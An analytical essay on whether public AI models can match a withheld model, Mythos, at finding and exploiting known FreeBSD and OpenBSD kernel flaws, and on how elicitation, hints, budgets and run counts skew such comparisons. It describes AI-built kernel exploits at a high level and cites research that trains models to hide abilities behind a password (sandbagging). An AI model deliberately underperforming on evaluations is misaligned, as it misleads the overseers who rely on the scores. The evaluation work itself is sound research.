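All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. On OpenBSD, only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole flaw. Kimi K2 came close, with a grade of A−, while Qwen3 32B got an F for declaring the code robust. AISLE later repeated the FreeBSD test three times, and the models found the flaw every time. For OpenBSD, Fort gives only one graded answer per model, so GPT-OSS-120b may have been lucky.

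AISLE published its prompts, so readers could see how much help the models had. In a Hacker News discussion started by johnfn, BoiledCabbage quoted the FreeBSD prompt. In it, AISLE told the models that the function handles messages from the network, that the length of the data comes from the message itself, and that the limit elsewhere in the system is 400 bytes. AISLE also showed them only 27 of the function's roughly 60 lines. That left the models to work out that 96 bytes were free and notice that nothing stopped a longer message.

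*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a former penetration tester, quotes the OpenBSD prompt, which included a request to consider how the program's comparisons behave "with sequence number wraparound". In that situation, two positions are so far apart that the comparison fails, so the prompt pointed the models to one of the three mistakes.

A test by another security company, Semgrep, suggests that this was the most useful hint AISLE could have given. Semgrep gave five models the same OpenBSD function without the hint, eight times each, and recorded which of the three mistakes they identified. It labelled the mistakes b, w and n, evidently for the missing bound, the wraparound and the null pointer (the deleted entry). The models identified the missing bound in 32 of 40 runs and the deleted entry in 29, but the wraparound in only 4. Even with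 the hint, only two of AISLE's eight models fully explained the wraparound.

Fort disclosed most of this. He wrote that the prompts often contained hints and that a real search would start from a whole program without hints, so his results were an upper bound on what these models would achieve alone. He also wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable, and that he objected to the idea that only Mythos could do such work.

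### Starting from a whole file

Semgrep also gave its models the whole file that contained each flaw. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports in its summary that none of the models found the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". The table counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model gave the right flaw as its main finding and explained either part of how it works (FreeBSD) or at least two of the three mistakes (OpenBSD).

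| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

(Semgrep's own totals differ slightly from its run-by-run records in a few places. The table leaves out one run in which DeepSeek R1 listed all three OpenBSD mistakes and then concluded that the code was safe.)

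The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given the whole file and in 53 of 80 when given only the flawed function. The models and the flaws were the same in both cases, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right function for the models. A small part of it is automatic, because a model that sees only one function can hardly attribute the flaw to another.

Summaries of this test often make the models look worse than they performed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* says they "still mostly failed" when given the function alone, which is true only if success means a complete explanation. No run earned Semgrep's top mark on FreeBSD, but that mark required identifying the 400-byte limit or the overflow that follows from it. The limit is defined outside the function, and AISLE had supplied it in its prompt. Semgrep's text reports five misses and three empty answers for DeepSeek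 R1 on the FreeBSD function, but its table credits the model with finding the right flaw in several runs.

The whole-file results also include near misses. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting a different flaw. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight, usually after another finding. Someone reading those reports would have had a useful lead, but would have had to check the wrong finding first.

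Semgrep wrote that its whole-file test followed Anthropic's method, and Anthropic did assign each copy of Mythos a single file. But Semgrep describes one plain prompt, while Mythos could run the program to check suspected flaws. Mythos also had many more attempts. A model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each run would miss it eight times in a row 43% of the time, but would almost certainly find it in 100 runs. Anthropic spread its thousand or so runs on OpenBSD over many files and did not publish how many runs on the faulty file missed the flaw. So Semgrep's zeros show that the public models were unreliable on a single reading, but not that Mythos was much better on one.

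Vidoc Security, which also sells tools for finding flaws, let the models narrow the search themselves. According to the company's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model under test first divided a file into chunks. A separate copy then examined each chunk and could open other files in the program to check its ideas. The prompts named the file and the lines to read but did not describe the flaw. In the FreeBSD file, the faulty function was the thirtieth of 42 chunks.

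GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. On FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library, they looked in roughly the right place but did not identify the flaw. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model noticed a missing check in the right function but misunderstood what the check was for.

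Opus had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so the chunks probably helped a great deal. Differences in marking may also have contributed, since Vidoc counted a run as exact if the model reached "the same core vulnerability or equivalent root cause", while Semgrep looked for three separate mistakes. GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain, because it noticed at least two of the three mistakes in seven of Semgrep's function-only runs but scored zero with Vidoc. With three runs per model and two marking schemes, the results are weak evidence of which of these models is better.

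The table sets the three tests beside Anthropic's own work.

| | Anthropic, with Mythos | AISLE | Semgrep | Vidoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code shown | Whole program | One function, shortened for FreeBSD | Whole file, or one function | Right file in chunks, other files available |
| Hints about the flaw | None | Source and size limit of the data (FreeBSD); wraparound (OpenBSD) | None | None |
| Runs | About 1,000 on OpenBSD | One per model, then three on FreeBSD | Eight per model | Three per model |
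| False alarms | A final copy of the model checked the reports | 12 of 18 runs wrong on repaired FreeBSD code | No test on safe code | No count |
| Working attack | Yes, on FreeBSD | No | No | No |

None of the three firms asked a model to search a whole program. Vidoc came closest, because its method could in principle cover one. It spent less than $30 per file, so 300 files would cost less than $9,000, which is below what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. But Vidoc ran its method only on files it already knew contained a flaw.

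All three firms also had products to sell. AISLE concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. Semgrep found that models do better when other software first picks out suspicious code, and Semgrep makes such software. Vidoc ended by recommending its own product. Anthropic also charges for Mythos and benefits when people believe that the model is uniquely powerful. These interests are a reason to read the prompts and the run-by-run results before the headlines. AISLE and Semgrep, to their credit, published enough to make that possible.

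### A university test with fixed rules

Two researchers at University College London, who were not promoting a security product, tried to settle the matter with stricter rules. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six flaws that they could link to Mythos from public evidence: the ones in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, one in Linux and three in FFmpeg. (For some of the FFmpeg flaws, the link to Mythos is a confident inference, since Anthropic had not listed them individually.)

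The researchers gave three models the right file and tools for reading code, but no hints about the flaw and no internet access. Each model tried to find each flaw three times, and a second stage checked its reports. The researchers then compared the reports by hand with the published repairs.

The models found the target flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 had five of these successes, three on FreeBSD and two on one of the FFmpeg flaws. While looking for one flaw on the list, it also stumbled on another in the same file. All nine attempts to find the OpenBSD flaw failed. Usually, a model failed because it settled on some other suspicious piece of code early and stopped looking.

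Kimi K2 is a useful check on AISLE's result. The model found the FreeBSD flaw every time AISLE showed it the shortened function, and came close on OpenBSD. When David and Gervais gave it the right files, it reported 21 candidates, none of which was a target. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the result fits Semgrep's finding that most of the difficulty lies in finding the right function within the file.

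The result for Anthropic's model is less useful. The paper calls the model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier in its methods, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. If the identifier is right, the single success in 18 attempts came from a model almost a year older than Mythos, so the result doesn't show how the newer Opus models would have done.

David and Gervais also limited each stage to 15 minutes and 30 uses of the tools, and the models could not run the programs to test their ideas. They cautioned that their results did not refute Anthropic's larger search or rule out that public models could find the flaws in a better set-up.

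Cutting off the internet was a sensible precaution, because a model with a search engine could have found the answers in fixes that were already public. OpenBSD's fix is dated 25 March (OpenBSD, 2026), and FreeBSD's came a day later. Vidoc does not say whether its models had internet access.

A model may also remember a flaw from its training. The blog flyingpenguin pointed out that FreeBSD had taken the faulty code from a University of Michigan project, and that MIT had repaired its own version in 2007. The blog concluded that Mythos had merely retrieved the old repair. That's possible, but the blog offers no evidence for it, and Mythos would still have had to notice that FreeBSD lacked the repair. If the old repair did help Mythos, it could have helped the public models too, which would make the FreeBSD flaw a poor test of either.

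### False alarms, and AISLE's reply

Fort answered the complaint that AISLE gave its models only the relevant code. He argued that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search anyway, so in practice the model does receive small pieces of code with context. AISLE's and Anthropic's systems both work this way.

This is a good reply for the FreeBSD context. A scaffold could read the surrounding files to find where the data comes from and how long it may be, and Vidoc's results show that public models can divide up a file and find the flaw without being told what it is. The OpenBSD hint is harder to defend, because a scaffold would have to prompt the models about wraparound wherever a program compares numbers of this kind, and handle any false alarms.

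Those reports are the main weakness in the argument. If a search covers *n* pieces of code, only one of them faulty, and the model wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the number of false alarms is

false alarms = f × (n − 1)

If 300 files had 42 chunks each, as Vidoc's FreeBSD file did, and the model wrongly flagged one chunk in ten, it would produce about 1,260 false alarms along with the one real flaw. A model that looks excellent when given only the faulty function could be useless in a search of this size.

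AISLE measured part of this problem after a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and found that the model still reported a flaw. Fort called it a fair test and ran six models three times each on the faulty and the repaired code. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral once, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. Most of the wrong answers claimed that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length in a form that can't be negative.

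Three of the six models reported the flaw whether or not it was there, so their perfect scores on the faulty code are weak evidence that they understood it. They do deserve some credit for calculating the overflow correctly.

The 12 wrong answers in 18 runs probably overstate how often these models would raise false alarms in a normal search. A newly repaired function still looks dangerous, more so than most operating system code, and Fort suspected that his prompt encouraged the models to find something. AISLE also could not run Mythos on the repaired function, so the result doesn't show how large the gap was between Mythos and these models.

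Fort claimed more broadly that models' security ability is "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one security task and poor at the next. As further evidence, he gave more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified it as safe, but many larger models did not. GPT-OSS-120b, the most reliable model on the FreeBSD repair, also got it wrong. However, AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it. Fort also writes that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but his table gives three of them partial or borderline passes.

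Anthropic had a stronger way to reject false alarms in the searches it described. Its scaffold ran the program with a tool that detects memory errors, and a report counted as confirmed if the model could trigger the error. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not yet encountered a false positive for FFmpeg. The method does not work for flaws that cause no memory error, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. In those cases, somebody has to judge whether the program is doing what its designers wanted.

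The models AISLE tested could not run code, so their false alarms were partly due to how they were tested. AISLE later built an automated pipeline that found the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models. In an independent rerun, clearbluejar cut the false alarms from 30 to 5 by adding a stage.

### Building a working attack

No model in the three firms' tests built an attack, though AISLE did ask for a description of one. Fort gave seven models a list of the defences FreeBSD lacked and asked how an attacker might proceed, and all seven produced plausible outlines. When he then described a practical obstacle, none of the models found the solution he credited to Mythos, but several suggested others he thought promising. AISLE did not try any of them, so some may not work.

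Fort may also have compared against the wrong attack. He described Mythos's attack as having 15 steps, while Carlini and colleagues described one with six. Someone else had published a 15-step attack a week before Anthropic's announcement. Ryan A. (2026), in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)*, reported that the security company Calif had used Claude to build that attack from FreeBSD's public warning about the flaw.

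Calif's result is the best evidence that a public model could do this part of the work. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working attacks in about four hours of its own working time. But it started from a known flaw, and a person sent it 44 prompts. Some were only questions about the write-up, but in others the person corrected its course, and in one they told it to study an earlier successful attack. Mythos found the flaw itself and built its attack without such guidance. Calif therefore showed that a skilled person with a public model could attack FreeBSD, which matters for marginal risk, but not whether an unskilled person could.

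Anthropic's claim was also mostly about this stage. According to flyingpenguin, Carlini wrote that the FreeBSD example was meant to show the attack, and that AISLE had tested only detection. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in May that Anthropic had been most worried about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Readers could easily have missed this in April because the announcement also emphasized the thousands of flaws Mythos had found.

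When Mythos and public models faced the same attack-building tasks, Mythos did better. In the Firefox comparison by Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 built a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these were not attacks on Firefox as people use it. Anthropic ran that comparison, but outside tests also favoured Mythos. Willison quoted results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks, on which Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that it improved on earlier models.

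The size of Mythos's lead also depends on the choice of substitute. Mythos looks like a different kind of model when compared with Opus 4.6, but its lead on ExploitGym over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, was about 30%. Testing GPT-5.4 instead would have shown a much larger gap.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found clearer evidence of improvement in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on a combined index of roughly fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test attacks. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because Anthropic and its partners had also greatly increased spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

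The two abilities are connected, though. Semgrep's founder argues in *Mythos* (2026) that building attacks was the model's biggest advance because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. A model that can build one can discard its own false alarms before a person has to read them. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all left this stage out, so their tests lacked one of the best ways to separate real flaws from false alarms.

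## Telling a weak model from a weak test

When a public model scores below a withheld one, the gap can have three sources. The withheld model may be more able, its testers may have drawn more out of it, or they may have given it an easier task. Write S(model, set-up, task) for a score, W for the withheld model and P for the public one. Suppose the developer tested W in set-up 1 on task 1, and outsiders tested P in set-up 2 on task 2. The gap, S(W,1,1) − S(P,2,2), is then the sum of three parts:

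ability = S(W,1,1) − S(P,1,1)

elicitation = S(P,1,1) − S(P,2,1)

task = S(P,2,1) − S(P,2,2)

Each line changes one thing. Only the ability line contains W, and the developer has already published W's score, so outsiders can estimate all three parts by running only the public model if they can rebuild the developer's set-up and task. If they can rebuild only the task, they can't separate ability from elicitation.

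*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for all three kinds of change. The team at Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, used 85 of the 100 puzzles in InterCode-CTF, a set of school-level hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string. In a plain set-up with one attempt, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85. In the best set-up that used only GPT-4o, with five attempts, it solved 79. The model and the puzzles were the same, so elicitation explains the whole difference of 62 percentage points. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini for everything but the planning lowered the score by 12 points, which is a difference in ability.

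The choice of puzzles also affected the scores. The team dropped 15 of the benchmark's 100 puzzles, mostly because they needed web pages that were no longer available. GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 in the benchmark's original test, and it solved 40 of the remaining 85 in the plain set-up. Its score therefore rose from 40% to 47%, although it solved the same number of puzzles.

The paper's headline comparison, 95% against an earlier 29%, doesn't separate differences between the models from differences in how they were tested. Google DeepMind got the 29% with Gemini 1.0 on 81 puzzles, while Palisade used newer OpenAI models and allowed five attempts. Some answers may also have come from memory, since Palisade's agent got nine puzzles right when the team told it to answer without solving them.

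### Prompts, attempts and tools

The three parts depend on one another, because a better set-up can help one model far more than another. An early example from 2024 involves CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of security tests. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking. In one test, the model had to write an input that made a small faulty program print an impossible score. Meta showed it the whole program and allowed it only one answer, with no reasoning.

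Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this was unrealistically hard. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model up to 16 steps in which to reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger.

| Set-up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
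| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo looked as good as GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt, but GPT-4 Turbo did far better with Naptime. A weak test can therefore hide a difference in ability as well as suggest one that doesn't exist. Anyone using GPT-3.5 as a stand-in for GPT-4 under Meta's rules would have wrongly concluded that the two were equally capable.

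The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw, and at first Naptime's didn't either. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts. Telling the model what counts as success is elicitation, whereas telling it where the flaw lies would make the task easier, as AISLE's hint about wraparound did for OpenBSD.

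More attempts take more computing but no extra thought. In the plain set-up, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised GPT-4's score on Palisade's puzzles by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 20. Such gains don't always reflect skill. In the second row of the table, both GPT models earned half marks by varying the length of their answers until one fell in the right range. Glazunov and Brand expected scores from that approach to level off at about 0.50.

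A tester can also let a model answer repeatedly within one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this on five benchmarks, and the share of tasks solved rose by 6 to 17 percentage points from the first answer to the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. Whether to count the larger gain depends on the kind of misuse being tested for. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, but someone asking an obscure chemistry question may not be able to tell which of ten answers is right.

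Longer runs especially help with hard tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of about $10 per run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon grew from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a test with a small budget understates the gap between the newest withheld model and an older public one.

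Tools matter most when the task is impossible without them. Without the extra software that Palisade had installed for its puzzles, its best agent lost only 3 of its 81 successes. Lacking a network connection hurt results far more. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two public hacking contests held in March 2025. Palisade's version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved 19 of 20 challenges in one and 5 of 62 in the other. About two thirds of those 62 required a connection to other machines, which Palisade's software wasn't built to make. Another team's agent solved 20 of the 62. The second contest may also have been harder, but Palisade's score of 5 out of 62 reflects its software more than Claude's ability.

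### Scaffolds and tuning

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested each model on the same questions with three different scaffolds. GAIA's questions require searching the web, reading files and combining the results. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another wrote a plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by up to 28 points between scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6.

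The 28-point range excludes runs affected by a software fault that mostly hit the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers shrinks the range to 14 points, so an ordinary bug could have hidden half the effect. Some of the range may also come from the simplest scaffold's different tool for reading the web. On the harder questions, with the faulty runs excluded, Opus depended most on its scaffold of the three Anthropic models. It was also the most capable of them, and Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

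A more elaborate scaffold is not always better. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which their developers had optimised for their own models. It resampled the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that these products are normally used interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

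Petrov and Volkov's first contest was too easy to show whether more engineering time helps. An agent that took 17 hours to develop and one that took about 500 both solved 19 of 20 challenges, so the second could have beaten the first by at most one.

Tuning, or further training of the model itself, usually costs the most. METR (2024) compared agents built on the raw version of GPT-4 with agents built on the versions OpenAI had tuned and released. OpenAI's tuning added 26 points, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools added less, and the gain was not statistically significant. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to add much to a model that its developer has already tuned well. But this result comes from one model in 2023, and the later results with Naptime and GAIA are reasons not to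 rely on it.

Testers rarely know how much ability a test has missed, because they don't know the model's true ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) got around this by training models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then trying to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a low score from prompting alone is weaker evidence about such a model than about one that users can reach only through a company's website.

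Some researchers express these gains as the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which some techniques improved performance as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would, while AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a range of 5 to 20 times. These estimates vary too widely to justify adding a standard allowance for poor elicitation to a low score, so evaluators have to measure the gain on the model in question.

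### What three or eight runs can show

Many of the Mythos comparisons rest on three or eight runs per model. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, it fails eight times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that eight failures leave reasonably open:

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.31

A model with no success in eight runs may therefore succeed almost a third of the time. For three successes in three runs, the same reasoning gives p³ = 0.05, so the true rate may be as low as 37%. A model with a success rate near a third could plausibly produce either result.

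Chance alone is unlikely to explain both companies' results. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. If the set-up made no difference and three of the eleven runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance that all three would be Vidoc's is 1 in 165, because there are 165 ways to choose three runs from eleven and only one gives that split. The two companies had two models and two flaws in common, so there were four chances for a striking split to appear. Multiplying by four raises the probability to about 2.4%.

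So the set-up probably mattered, unless the marking explains the difference. It might on FreeBSD, where Opus had the same record as on OpenBSD, 0 of 8 in Semgrep's runs and 3 of 3 in Vidoc's. In seven of Semgrep's FreeBSD runs, Opus named the right function after a wrong first guess, and a more generous marker might have passed those. On OpenBSD, Semgrep classed all eight runs as complete misses, a grade below the one for naming the right function second. A more generous marker is unlikely to have passed them, although generous marking could have inflated Vidoc's three passes.

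Small chances add up over many attempts. Qwen 3.6 Plus found the OpenBSD flaw in one of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. If one in eight is its true rate, the chance of at least one success in 30 runs is

1 − (7/8)³⁰ ≈ 98%

But one success in eight is also compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, which would give only about a 17% chance of at least one success in 30 runs. The formula also works only for repeated attempts at the same task. GPT-4o solved 31% of Palisade's puzzles in one attempt. If it had had a 31% chance on every puzzle, it would have solved 97% of them within ten attempts. It solved only 51%, because some puzzles were easy for it and others nearly hopeless.

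Even at a rate of one in eight, about 26 of the 30 reports on a file known to contain a flaw would put some other finding first. Someone who searched 50 files, with 30 runs on each and one main finding per run, would collect 1,500 reports, of which about four would describe the flaw. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 250 hours. An automatic check like the one in Anthropic's scaffold would remove most of that work. Without one, the 98% chance that at least one run finds the flaw is useful only if somebody reads the reports.

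### AISLE's second test and an independent rerun

Critics had complained that AISLE picked out the faulty code for its models. AISLE responded with a program called nano-analyzer, which Fort describes in *System Over Model* as deliberately simple. For every file, a cheap model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model looks for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times, using a text search of the whole program, and gives a verdict in a final request. The pipeline never runs the program it is examining.

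Fort gave six models the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file, before and after the repair, and ran each model three times on both versions. They reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty file and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the repaired one. GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that series, found the flaw in two of its three runs, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 14%. GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm on the repaired code every time in AISLE's earlier test but raised none here, so for that model, at least, the earlier set-up largely caused the false alarms.

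AISLE wrote the pipeline after the FreeBSD flaw became public, and tuned its prompts to common memory errors of that kind. Fort's results table leaves out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. He also tried the pipeline on 15 flaws that AISLE had found earlier in OpenSSL, an encryption library. It detected only a handful reliably, and he tabulated the one it detected best.

A search for unknown flaws is a better test, because nobody can fit the prompts to the answer. Fort ran GPT-5.4-nano over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the pipeline's own review. He checked the 30 or 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from more capable coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug in the same part of the system as the Mythos flaw. All of AISLE's scans and tests together cost under $100. These results are good evidence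 that very small models can find new bugs without being told where to look. They are weaker evidence that small models equal Mythos, because Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 or 40 were wrong, and the severity of the most serious find, a 26-year-old memory error, was still undecided.

Fort also wrote that scanning any directory containing the faulty file would give the same result as scanning the file alone. The independent programmer clearbluejar tested this claim in *System Over Model, Tested* by running the pipeline on a directory of about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both models seemed to fail. Gemma 4 31B dismissed the flaw, citing a length check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw, but its three reviews came out uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the pipeline discarded the finding.

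Then clearbluejar repeated the steps that had gone wrong. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 new scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding held up in 11 of 14 new reviews. Gemma's first result had been bad luck that should happen about once in 18 runs. Someone who read only the first run would have seen an explicit reasoning error and might well have mistaken it for a limit of the model.

Reruns like these can inflate a model's success rate if testers repeat only the failures. Fixing the number of runs beforehand prevents this. To its credit, clearbluejar's post also reports reruns of false alarms. Gemma once reported a flaw in the repaired code, then correctly cleared the code in all six reruns.

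False alarms were harder to eliminate. Gemma's first scan produced 30 accepted findings, but when clearbluejar checked them all against the code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the Mythos flaw. In the extra stage, clearbluejar asked the same model to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could supply data. This cut Gemma's list from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. Gemma's 30 findings did not include the Mythos flaw, so clearbluejar submitted it to this stage separately, and it passed all five times. The experiment cost about $12.

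### When a failure counts against the model

Anyone who dislikes a low score can object that the testers did not try hard enough, and no experiment can rule out a better set-up. If that objection were always accepted, no test could show that a public model is weaker than a withheld one. Testers therefore need a rule, chosen before they see the results, for when to stop improving the set-up and accept a low score.

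Guidelines from METR (2024) first separate failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as when the software cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. A careful person with no special expertise can spot these, and METR says testers should fix them all. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. METR advises testers to work on those with one set of tasks and measure the result on another, so that they don't merely fit the set-up to the answers. They may stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR called these recommendations informed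 guesses that it had not yet tested. Gemma's imaginary length check suggests that testers should also try to reproduce a failure before classifying it.

The two models also need equal budgets. Giving both the same number of tokens and attempts is the natural way to compare ability. For marginal risk, giving both the same amount of money is more relevant, because attackers have to pay for their attempts. By Fort's figures, GPT-OSS-20b costs about one eight-hundredth as much per token as Mythos, so the same sum buys hundreds of times as many attempts. A public model can therefore do better than a withheld one on equal money even if it does worse on equal tokens and attempts.

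Testers can then raise the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues put a number on this. If y(B) is the score in per cent at the largest budget B, the remaining growth is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

which is the number of points that a tenfold increase would add at the current pace. They call growth weak when g is below 1. Without the formula it's easy to misjudge a plateau. On TerminalBench, a set of programming tasks, raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points on average. But the budget had grown by little more than a third, and at that pace a tenfold increase would add about nine points. All six models were still improving. METR's check of Claude Code did find something close to a plateau, since a fourfold budget barely changed the result.

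A plateau shows only that more of the same won't help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues gained 0.3 points by raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million, but letting the models revise their answers raised the share that passed by 14 points. GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt would have levelled off at about 0.50 however many attempts it had, but it reached 1.00 with the Naptime scaffold. A tester should therefore try at least one different kind of change, such as another scaffold, before concluding that the model is weak.

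Scores don't always plateau as the computing budget grows. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that they rose steadily across the whole range tested. Such a score should be reported as a minimum, with the budget stated beside it. For testers who can't afford to continue, the security company Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a reasonable place to stop.

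Once testers have repaired the irrelevant faults, matched the budgets, seen scores level off and tried another kind of set-up, it's fair to count the remaining failures against the model. Anyone who still believes the model could do better should produce a set-up in which it does, as Palisade and Project Zero did.

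## Checking the developer's claim for exaggeration

All these repairs concern the public model's score. The developer's own figure can also mislead, making the gap look too wide however carefully outsiders test the public model. A developer can exaggerate even when its result is true, by claiming more than the result supports.

### How a true result becomes an exaggerated claim

Samples are the easiest evidence to cherry-pick. OpenAI picked the pictures it showed for DALL-E from 512 attempts per request. If one attempt in a hundred were superb, a batch of 512 would contain at least one superb picture 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵¹²), and readers who saw only that picture would think the model usually drew this well. A reviewer can ask how many attempts the developer made for each sample or, better, write the requests beforehand and keep the first answer to each. A chosen sample is still some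 evidence about misuse if the developer states the number of attempts, because a forger can also make 512 pictures and keep one.

Developers often leave failures and costs out of their claims. In November 2026, OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source programs, reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a tool and code library that billions of devices use to transfer data. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg thought the reports were good but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, though his team had also recently made its own definition of a vulnerability stricter. The scanner's count was nine times the maintainers' count, so it's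 safer to count only the flaws that a program's maintainers confirm, and to divide the cost of the whole search by that number. Anthropic did publish the total cost of its OpenBSD search, not just the cost of the successful run.

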